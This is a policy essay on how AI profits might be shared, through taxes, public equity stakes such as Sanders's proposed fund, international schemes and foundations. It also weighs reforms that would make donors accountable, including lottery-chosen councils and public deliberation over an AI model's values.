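Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The government could pay those workers directly, or fund clinics and schools that also help people who never had a job. If it chose badly, citizens could vote for someone else. Poor citizens have less influence over elections than rich ones do, but more than they have over Musk's gifts.

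Governments can also distribute public money for political advantage. In September 2026 President Trump promised $5,000 to every American adult if his party kept control of Congress, The Korea Times reported. Voters could at least reject that offer. But a flat payment is no better matched to need than a flat gift of shares, and a government can make the payment far larger than the gift.

Existing tax systems also depend heavily on incomes that AI might reduce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies across three stages: AI remains a tool, then fully automates some essential tasks, and finally automates all of them. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. These taxes could work well at the first stage but collapse at the last, when the government would have to tax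 capital, land, consumption or AI itself. A company that had grown rich by then would also have more money to lobby against the change.

The most serious objection to relying on national taxes is that each government will spend the money on its own people. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens, the small units of text and other data that AI models process, points out that a few rich countries hold most of the advanced chips and leading companies. Those countries can tax the technology at its source, while others have to rent it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may reverse development strategies based on cheap labour. A country could therefore lose its export jobs to American software while the American government collected the tax.

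A tax on AI use would let poor countries collect some revenue without the US government's permission. But if people in a country of 20 million spent $100 million a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise only 50 cents per person a year. The tax would also make AI more expensive there. Someone who had lost her job but never used AI would have little reason to accept 50 cents a year as her share of the benefits.

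### Public ownership

A public stake gives citizens a claim on a company's value as well as its yearly profits. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a national fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

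*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill's official summary, explains the mechanism:

- The tax applies to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, computing, data centres or advanced robotics.
- Companies that also have other businesses must separate them within 90 days, so that the public owns half of the AI part only.
- The fund pays the Treasury 5% of its market value each year, for direct payments and for services such as health care and housing.
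- Seven commissioners vote the shares. The President nominates them from a list that Congress provides, the Senate confirms them, and no more than four may belong to one party.

The fund could pay for less at first than the announcement suggests. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. If everyone got more than $1,000, almost nothing would be left for health care or housing until the fund grew.

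It is also unclear where the cash would come from. TAG24 describes OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making, and such companies seldom pay dividends. If the fund raised all its payments by selling shares, it would have to sell 5% of them every year, and its 50% stake would fall to 25% in less than 14 years, gradually reducing the public's control.

The threshold is also badly designed. A company with $199 million in AI receipts owes nothing, while one that sells slightly more loses half its equity. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted obligations to rise gradually because a sudden jump rewards companies for staying below the threshold. They also noted that American owners might challenge a government acquisition of their shares as a taking that required compensation. If a court agreed, the government could owe shareholders about $7 trillion, the full value of the fund.

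Sanders told the AP (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026) that the public would not lose money even if AI valuations collapsed. He is right that the government would not have paid for the shares. But if the shares lost 60% of their value, the yearly payment would drop from $1,029 to about $412, and a family that had come to rely on it would certainly feel the loss.

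#### Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway, whose funds grew out of oil revenue and show that public ownership can last for decades. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil, whereas Sanders would take shares from existing owners (reported in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs and research. That is a reasonable argument for paying the public something, but it does not justify a share of half, since the companies also supplied engineers, chips and a great deal of money.

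Alaska's fund has over $89 billion, according to the bill's summary, so it is not much larger than Anthropic's. But Alaska has only about 740,000 residents, so 5% of the fund would give each of them about $6,000. They received only $1,000 in 2025 because the state spends most of what it draws from the fund on public services. A governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016. Two years later Alaskans elected a candidate who promised to restore it, but legislators have mostly refused. Residents can clearly influence the arrangement, but one election was not enough to restore the larger payment.

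Norway's fund is worth $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, or about $410,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, mainly on public services, and doesn't pay citizens a dividend. Someone whose medical care costs more than a cash dividend would cover might prefer Norway's arrangement, while someone whose government runs poor hospitals might prefer Alaska's dividend.

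#### A regulator that owns half the company

DeHaven's other objection is harder for Sanders to answer. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, so he thinks it can't remain neutral if it also owns them. If a safety rule lowered the fund's value by 10%, or $700 billion, each resident's yearly payment would fall by about $103. Voters and officials would have a reason to tolerate a dangerous product, much as the OpenAI Foundation has a reason to avoid a damaging study.

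Sanders can fairly answer that a government that taxes company profits already has a financial interest in them. The bill also requires commissioners to consider workers, public safety, competition and the environment as well as the fund's solvency, and reserves one seat for an expert in AI safety. But a yearly cheque would make the cost of each safety rule much more visible to voters. The seven commissioners would also vote half the shares of companies that are supposed to compete with each other.

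Norway reduces this conflict by investing its fund only abroad, and TAG24 notes that the fund will not hold more than 10% of any listed company. An American fund could follow that example by holding small, non-voting stakes in many industries. But one of Sanders's main aims is to stop reckless AI companies, and such a fund would have little power to do so, whereas a regulator that owns no shares could do it without the same conflict.

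TAG24 gives the bill almost no chance of passing, but the idea of a public stake has supporters well beyond Sanders. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds. Within the Trump administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favours putting AI shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Individual accounts would keep politicians from voting the shares, but millions of small owners would find it hard to act together. A single fund could act for them if they could trust its managers.

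### Sharing with other countries

Sanders says that AI draws on the knowledge of humanity, but his fund would pay only Americans. If a novelist in Ohio has a claim because companies trained models on her books, a novelist in Lagos whose books they used has the same claim. Sharing the $350 billion equally among 8.2 billion people would give each about $43. Sharing it only among people in extreme poverty would give each about $437, or about $2,190 for a family of five. Congress has little electoral reason to choose either option, even if the worst-off people live in other countries.

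International law contains a precedent for sharing benefits across borders. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applied this principle to seabed minerals beyond national waters. No state may claim them, and the International Seabed Authority must organise mining for everyone's benefit, with particular regard to developing countries. When a company from a rich country applies to explore a site, it may have to identify two areas of similar value so that the Authority can reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise.

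The rule changed who could claim the minerals but has been much less successful at distributing money. Rich countries objected to the original terms, and a 1994 agreement removed the duty to transfer mining technology and weakened other parts of the scheme. The United States never joined the convention. By 2025 the Authority still had no mining revenue to share because commercial mining had not begun. That year, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under American law instead of going through the Authority.

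AI is a harder case than seabed minerals, which had no owner when governments wrote the rule. Companies already own the AI models, and the chips are in particular countries. The United States would have to accept restrictions on a valuable existing industry, not just on mining that might happen later. A treaty could share a fixed percentage of profits without claiming ownership of the companies, but it would still need the agreement of the governments with the most to lose.

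*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes some less comprehensive options. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues sketched a Windfall Trust that would hold assets for all living people. The benefits could also include computing power and technical support. Free access to a medical chatbot is of little use in a clinic without electricity, so a fund that paid only for software might help cities but not the poorest villages.

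A fixed international share could be easier to defend to people in those villages than any national arrangement, because it would include them from the start. How much say they had in changing it would depend on its rules. If each government had one vote, a farmer in a dictatorship would have no effective say, and her rulers might keep the money. Paying people directly would prevent some of this theft, but a trustee in another country would then decide who qualified. Letting recipients elect some trustees would help, though it might be very hard to hold a fair election across 150 countries.

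### Enormous gains, or none

Some arrangements produce very little even when the promised share is large and companies become very profitable. The following table considers one company in a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size. For stakes, it shows each owner's part of the profit after a 21% tax, whether the company pays it out or keeps it.

| Yearly profit | Windfall Clause | Profits tax at 21% | 5% charitable stake | 50% public stake |
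|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $21 billion | $4 billion | $39.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $210 billion | $39.5 billion | $395 billion |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | $630 billion | $118.5 billion | $1,185 billion |

The Windfall Clause gives the public less than an ordinary profits tax at every level shown. It was a reasonable way to start a discussion in 2020, when extreme profits seemed remote and companies could sign at little cost, but its rates would do little about disruption that occurs before profits become extreme. If profits did reach that level, the clause could still help people abroad whom a national tax would exclude.

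An international treaty has no column because the amount it raised would depend on the percentage of profits that governments agreed to share. That amount would grow with the industry. Fixed contributions from governments would be safer for recipients if AI profits were disappointing, but could soon look trivial if AI succeeded.

Shares have another advantage when profits are uncertain. Investors have already paid enormous sums for companies that make losses, so a fund can sell some shares now and buy other investments. It would keep that money even if AI failed, but would miss part of the gain if AI succeeded. Norway accepts the same trade-off when it turns oil revenue into a broad portfolio, and Anthropic's Fund could also diversify once it was free to sell. Children who follow Musk's advice to keep their SpaceX shares would get the full gain if the company succeeded, but could lose that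 money if it failed.

AI could also produce huge benefits without huge profits. If many companies sold equally good models, competition would push prices down. Patients and small businesses might gain a great deal, while the companies had little profit to share with a translator who had lost her living. None of the options in the table would help her much. She would need ordinary public support, which a government could fund by taxing those who gained, or by taxing consumption.

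Taxation is the best foundation for sharing the benefits within a country because it can reach gains that never appear as an AI company's profit, and citizens can change both the rate and the spending. A modest public stake in AI companies, without voting rights, could supplement it if a few companies captured most of the gains. Neither gives foreigners a reliable share, so a legislature that took seriously the need to justify its choices to the worst-off would reserve part of the revenue for people abroad, even though they can't reward legislators with votes.

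Anthropic's private fund could now send its $3.7 billion to 3.7 million of the world's poorest households each year and let them decide how to spend it. Anthropic would still decide how much to share and with whom, but the money would help people whom American politics tends to leave out. The total would be only about 1% of what Sanders's fund would pay to Americans.

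## How could donors be made answerable, and at what cost?

Anthropic's Fund could send money to the world's poorest households every year without owing them an explanation. Reformers want donors to give reasons, spend sooner, take less public money or let other people decide how the money is spent. These reforms address different complaints, and some worsen the problem behind another.

### Publishing grants, reasons and conflicts

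Foundations already list their grants in public tax returns. Congress could require the same of philanthropic LLCs and donor-advised funds, and could ask every large funder to explain its biggest grants and disclose staff ties to the recipients. *Can Philanthropy Save Public Science?*, an essay from CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, also calls for science funders to disclose who convened the experts and who chose the questions. That would be useful in AI safety, where a funder's published list of topics affects what researchers study before there are any grants to report.

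A funder that backs long shots could also publish its forecasts before the results come in. If it gives each of 100 unrelated grants a 10% chance of success and those forecasts are right, about ten should succeed. The chance of two or fewer succeeding would be only 0.2%, so a result that bad would mean the forecasts were almost certainly too high.

There is some evidence from medicine that committing in advance changes what people report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large American trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary heart treatment was also improving, which makes a new drug's benefit harder to show.

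If a funder published only a paragraph and a forecast after each decision, its staff would have little reason to become as cautious as Karnofsky feared. But disclosure doesn't give anyone the power to change a decision, and a scientist who learns that her field's only funder has a conflict of interest can't apply elsewhere.

### Faster payouts and end dates

Some critics want to raise the 5% payout. Take a $10 billion foundation whose investments earn 5% a year above inflation:

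| | 5% payout | 10% payout |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first year | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Total spending over 20 years | $9.8 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Assets left after 20 years | $9.5 billion | $3.2 billion |

The higher rate gets subsidised money to charities sooner, which addresses the complaint that donors hoard it. But it also doubles the foundation's spending in the first year, and for the first 13 years the foundation spends more than it would have at 5%. A higher payout is therefore a poor way to address the complaint that one donor dominates a field, at least for the people who work in the field now.

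In 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley proposed a deadline for donor-advised funds. Donors would get the immediate income tax deduction only if the money would leave the account within 15 years. Congress did not pass their bill.

An end date limits how long a donor can bind people who come after her. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told his trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and his fund closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. His best-known programme helped build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder (2011) found that these schools account for a sizeable part of the educational gains that Black southerners made between the wars. Rosenwald paid only about 15% of the cost. Public money covered most of it, and Black families, whose taxes already paid for schools that excluded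 their children, raised slightly more than he did.

A limit of 30 or 40 years on the foundation's life would have left plenty of time for Warren Weaver's molecular biology programme, which took only 19 years from his arrival to the foundation's planned exit. The discovery argument may therefore not need foundations that can wait much longer than that. Closure can be painful, though, if no other funder is ready to take over. The Gates Foundation announced in 2025 that it would spend about $200 billion and close at the end of 2045. Health programmes that come to depend on its $10 billion a year will need another source by then.

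### Less tax relief, or fairer relief

Congress could replace the charitable deduction with a flat tax credit. A 25% credit would save donors $250 on a $1,000 gift, whatever their tax bracket. This would answer the objection that the public pays more towards rich people's causes than towards poor people's. Congress could also delay tax relief on gifts to donor-advised funds until the money reaches a working charity.

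The main worry is that donors would give less, and economists disagree about how much less. Miguel Almunia and colleagues (2020), using British tax records, estimated that a 10% rise in the cost of giving reduces donations by about 3%. John Peloza and Piers Steel (2005), in a review of earlier studies, put the average reduction from the same rise at more than 10%.

The difference is large for a gift of $100 million in cash on which the donor gets 35% back. If Congress abolished the relief, the Treasury would save $35 million. On the British estimate, charities would lose about $12 million, and a government that spent its savings well could easily make up for that. If a 10% rise in the cost of giving reduces giving by 11%, charities would lose about $38 million, which is more than the Treasury would save.

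Taxing foundations directly is another option. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the tax on investment income from 1.39% to as much as 10% for the largest foundations, but the Senate dropped the increase. A $10 billion foundation that earned $700 million in a year would have paid $70 million instead of about $10 million, and the same trustees would still have controlled the rest.

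None of these changes would do much about a donor who gives through an LLC and claims little tax relief. If foundations lost their tax advantages, more donors would probably choose LLCs, and the public would know less about their giving.

### Boards that the donor does not control

A board with an outside majority can stop a donor from acting on a whim, or a company from using its charity to protect itself. This works only if someone other than the donor chooses the outsiders and the donor cannot dismiss them. The veto in Rockefeller's abandoned charter and the conditions the attorneys general set for OpenAI were partial versions of this arrangement.

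A foundation can be independent of its donor without being accountable to the public. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976 because he thought the foundation no longer appreciated the capitalism that had paid for it. Its trustees were independent of the family by then, but no voter or grantee had chosen them.

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk is a closer parallel to OpenAI. A charitable foundation holds about 28% of its capital and 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after a dispute with the foundation over who should sit on the company's board, the chairman and six other directors said they would leave. The foundation's chairman, a former chief executive of the company, then became the company's chairman as well. So a foundation can use its control, but this dispute was mostly about commercial performance, and it left the two boards more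 closely connected.

### Letting affected people choose the grants

In participatory grantmaking, the intended beneficiaries decide who gets the money. The Disability Rights Fund, for example, gives disabled activists seats on the committee that recommends its grants. This approach directly answers the charge of paternalism, and it can reduce a donor's influence if she accepts the committee's choices.

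Some of the best evidence comes from foreign aid. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel (2012) studied GoBifo, a programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages about $4,700 each, or roughly $100 per household, and let them choose how to spend it. Facilitators pressed villages to include women and young people in the decisions. A lottery assigned half of 236 villages to the programme, and those villages ended up with more and better public facilities and more trade than the others. But when the researchers watched how villages made later decisions, they found no sign that women or young people had gained influence.

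The other villages got no grants, so the trial can't show whether villagers chose better than a donor would have. Benjamin Olken (2010) came closer to testing the value of taking part. In 49 Indonesian villages he compared projects chosen at meetings, which tended to attract local leaders, with projects chosen by a vote of all adults. The projects were fairly similar, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied. People seem to value having a say even when it hardly changes the result, as critics of philanthropic power would expect.

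Priya Shanker, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, applies this to Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift for schools in Newark. She suggests he could have started by listening to residents, then paid for parent organising and given residents a way to set priorities. She admits nobody can know whether pupils would have learned more.

### A council chosen by lot

People who volunteer to choose grants may not resemble the people affected. A lottery can partly correct this. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress to a German chemical and drug fortune, let 50 residents of Austria give away €25 million of her inheritance. Haselmayer (2024), in *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats*, describes how the organisers chose them:

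1. They invited 10,000 people aged 16 or over, whom the interior ministry had drawn at random from the population register. The organisers expected about 5% to sign up, but 14% did, or 1,424 people.
2. The volunteers were unrepresentative. Graduates signed up at more than twice the rate their share of the population would suggest, and people with only compulsory schooling at less than half. People who thought Austria's wealth was fairly distributed also signed up at about half the expected rate.
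3. A second draw selected 50 members who matched the population on nine criteria, including income, education, birthplace and opinion about the distribution of wealth. People with only compulsory schooling were still two members short.

The council met in Salzburg on six weekends between March and June. Members heard lectures, then worked in groups on particular subjects. They got €1,200 per weekend, plus travel, childcare and interpreters, whereas Austria's earlier climate assembly had paid its members €100. Engelhorn put the money in a trust account before the first meeting. The council couldn't give it to political parties, profit-making organisations, or groups that were unconstitutional or inhumane, but was otherwise free to choose the recipients.

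Fifty citizens chose 77 organisations to receive an Austrian heiress's €25-million fortune, an average of about €325,000 each. A homelessness charity, a nature conservation group, the left-wing Momentum Institute and Attac Austria, which campaigns against neoliberal economic policy, each received over €1 million (Paternoster, 2024, *Austrian heiress lets fifty citizens decide who will get her €25-million fortune*). Women's shelters got €300,000.

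*Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer and Schindler, 2024) describes a survey of the council's members, which the council itself commissioned. Of the 39 members who replied, 37 called the council a good or very good thing. Even if all 11 who didn't reply were unhappy, approval would still be 74%. But about a fifth of respondents thought some members had too much influence, and about 40% would have liked different experts, at least to some extent. One member said the mood worsened as decisions about money came closer, and described people offering to support each other's proposals.

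Engelhorn may have got the result she wanted, since she had campaigned for wealth taxes and her council gave large sums to two organisations that also support them. The second draw stopped volunteers who shared her view from dominating, and about 70% of Austrians think wealth is unfairly distributed, so the gifts may reflect majority opinion. But her project's organisers also set the topic, and the council's German name described its task as giving wealth back. A fairer test would have used experts chosen jointly by supporters and opponents of wealth taxes.

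Engelhorn also decided how much money to give and that Austrian residents would control it. Haselmayer (2024), in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, notes that the council had no connection to political institutions. Haselmayer also reports a survey of 1,002 Austrian residents in which about a third of the poorest quarter were satisfied with the country's democracy, compared with about half of everyone else. The council gave some poorer people power over €25 million, but not over the tax laws it spent much of its time discussing. It also struggled to draw attention to its method. Theine, Verita and Gartiser (2025), in *Über Reichtum berichten*, studied 162 news items and found that many focused on Engelhorn.

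Engelhorn's method would be hard to scale up to AI wealth if councils had to choose individual grants. Anthropic's Fund would need well over 100 such councils a year to distribute $3.7 billion. A single council could instead decide how to divide the money between, say, displaced workers and the poorest people abroad, and leave individual grants to specialists.

### Deliberating about an AI model's values

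AI companies also make choices on other people's behalf when they decide how their models should respond. In the University of Geneva's *Routledge Handbook on AI & Philanthropy* (2024), the philosopher Diana Acosta-Navas compares large philanthropic foundations with the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies adapt. In her view, a foundation promotes its donor's idea of the social good and a model reflects its developers' values and priorities, while the people affected have little insight into or control over either. Both kinds of power are concentrated because few people can afford to fund a large foundation and few companies can afford to train such a model.

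The comparison is useful but inexact, because a dissatisfied customer can usually switch to another model, whereas a researcher may have only one possible funder. But a model's defaults can affect people who never chose it, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to answer complaints.

Acosta-Navas thinks public deliberation about a model's values could counteract this concentration of power, although she also discusses the drawbacks of this approach, which she calls deliberative alignment. OpenAI uses the same name for an unrelated training method that doesn't involve the public. That method, announced in December 2024, teaches models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

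Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried public deliberation in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles that its staff had previously chosen. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

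Software then sorted voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one supported a statement, about 79% of all voters would support it, but it would score only 0.475 and miss the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74 and be included. The process therefore protected minorities somewhat more than majority rule would, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule.

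But it protected only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to detect. Disabled people, for example, would have no veto if they were spread evenly across both groups. The public's constitution did include a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, but only because most other voters supported it too.

The two constitutions overlapped by about half, with the public's putting more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well on language and mathematics tests and showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested. They did not directly measure whether it followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this was still an open question. Its experiments suggest that models trained this way follow rules about what to avoid better than rules about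 what to do. More than half of the public's principles were about what to do.

Anthropic's staff kept much control over the result. Together with their partners, they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, wrote the 21 statements that started the vote, and set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as the company's. Most of these choices were sensible for an experiment, but the screening excluded people who may still be affected by AI, for example through a benefits office that uses a chatbot.

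Anthropic later added a principle about disability from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and changed parts of its rules for models in response. In each case the company decided which suggestions to accept, as OpenAI had with its advisory commission on the charity, so consultation could improve the product without giving the public any power over it.

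Participation may also be happening at the wrong level. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that it works best in a specific setting, which general-purpose models lack, and suggest involving people where a profession or community puts a model to use. A panel of benefit claimants could say much more about a system that checks their claims than about how a chatbot should discuss the moon landing.

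### What shared decisions cost

The Engelhorn council took five months from sending invitations to reaching its decision, while Coefficient Giving has approved a large grant in 12 days. Delay matters less when setting priorities, which may last for years, than when funding a researcher whose salary is about to run out.

Groups may also avoid strange ideas. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) asked 142 medical researchers to rate 15 research proposals and found that they gave lower scores to the more novel ones. The voting rule can make this much worse or much better. Suppose that each of five panel members has an independent 30% chance of liking an odd project:

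| Who has to approve? | Chance that it gets funded |
|---|---|
| One member acting alone | 30% |
| Three of the five | 16% |
| All five | 0.2% |
| Any one of the five | 83% |

A panel doesn't have to be more cautious than a single grantmaker. It could give each member a small budget to spend without the others' consent, though it would then fund more bad projects.

Organised groups are a harder problem, because they have more time and more reason to turn up than anyone else. Choosing panel members by lot helps, but a lobby can still approach them once their names are known. Lay members may also misjudge technical work. Parents can say whether they fear a chatbot's effect on their children more than its effect on their own jobs, but few could tell whether a proposed experiment would detect either. It is reasonable to leave technical judgements to specialists, provided the panel can later ask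 whether they followed its priorities.

### When the overseer wants to punish

Reforms that give officials more power over donors also give those officials a way to punish critics. AP's *George Soros’ foundations pledge $300M for US democracy amid attacks on nonprofits* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused the Soros family of supporting violence, as part of a broad effort, begun in 2025, to influence nonprofits and their funders. The President and his allies issued executive orders, withheld funding and threatened investigations. Allies in Congress asked the tax authorities and the Justice Department to investigate nonprofits they accused of supporting terrorism, illegal immigration or climate programmes they opposed. In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered law enforcement to investigate nonprofits that support antifa, a loose label for far-left groups.

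*Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026), a partisan document from Democrats on the House Administration Committee, accuses the administration of using the tax authorities against organisations it dislikes. Investigating a nonprofit that finances violence would be proper whatever its politics, but an investigation is expensive for its target even if it finds nothing. Soros's foundations responded that they would not be intimidated and pledged $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States, but a small charity that depends on one nervous donor can't respond like that.

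A 1998 law bars the President and most senior officials from asking for an audit of a particular taxpayer, but it exempts the Attorney General, which leaves a large gap in the protection. Disclosure carries risks too. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must give the state the names of their major donors, partly because donors might face reprisals. Companies can also target their critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it and asked some of them about their funders.

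These dangers are a reason to prefer some reforms to others, not to leave donors alone. A payout rule or a flat tax credit applies to every donor and leaves officials little to decide, but an official who could revoke tax exemptions for acting against "the public interest" could use that power to destroy an opponent. When officials need discretion, as with a charity that controls an AI company, they should have to give written reasons that a court can review. Starr Murphy's warning that officials on a foundation's board would come under political pressure seems more convincing now than it did in 1910.

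### Which reforms suit which donors?

Large donors need more oversight than small ones, but control over the technology matters more than size:

| Donor | Control over AI | Reforms that fit | Reforms that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who gives $10,000 | None | A flat tax credit | Having to publish reasons |
| Large foundation in a crowded field | Slight | A public list of grants, a minimum payout and an end date | Public approval of each grant |
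| Donor who dominates a small field | Strong influence over research | Published reasons and forecasts, longer grants, and a share of the budget for independent panels | A higher payout |
| Fund that controls an AI company | Direct | An outside majority on the board, a court-supervised enforcer, and a binding public say over priorities | Disclosure or tax changes alone |

Coefficient Giving could adopt the reforms in the third row without waiting for a law. If it expects to commit $1 billion to AI safety in a year, it could give $100 million of that to panels whose members it doesn't choose, and let each member fund projects without the others' approval. Some of the money would go to work that Coefficient Giving considers mistaken, including research on whether it has chosen the right problems. It would still control 90% of its budget, so it would have to cut its own plans only modestly.

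More is at stake in the fourth row, and voluntary reform is less reliable there because the company's interests are involved. Anthropic has not yet written the rules for its Fund, so it could still let a council drawn by lot from several countries decide how to divide the money between groups of recipients. The council would need Engelhorn's most important safeguard, which was that she gave up the money before the first meeting, so nobody had to worry about whether she would like the result. Anthropic still owns its Fund, and if the council could only advise the company, the process would be another consultation.
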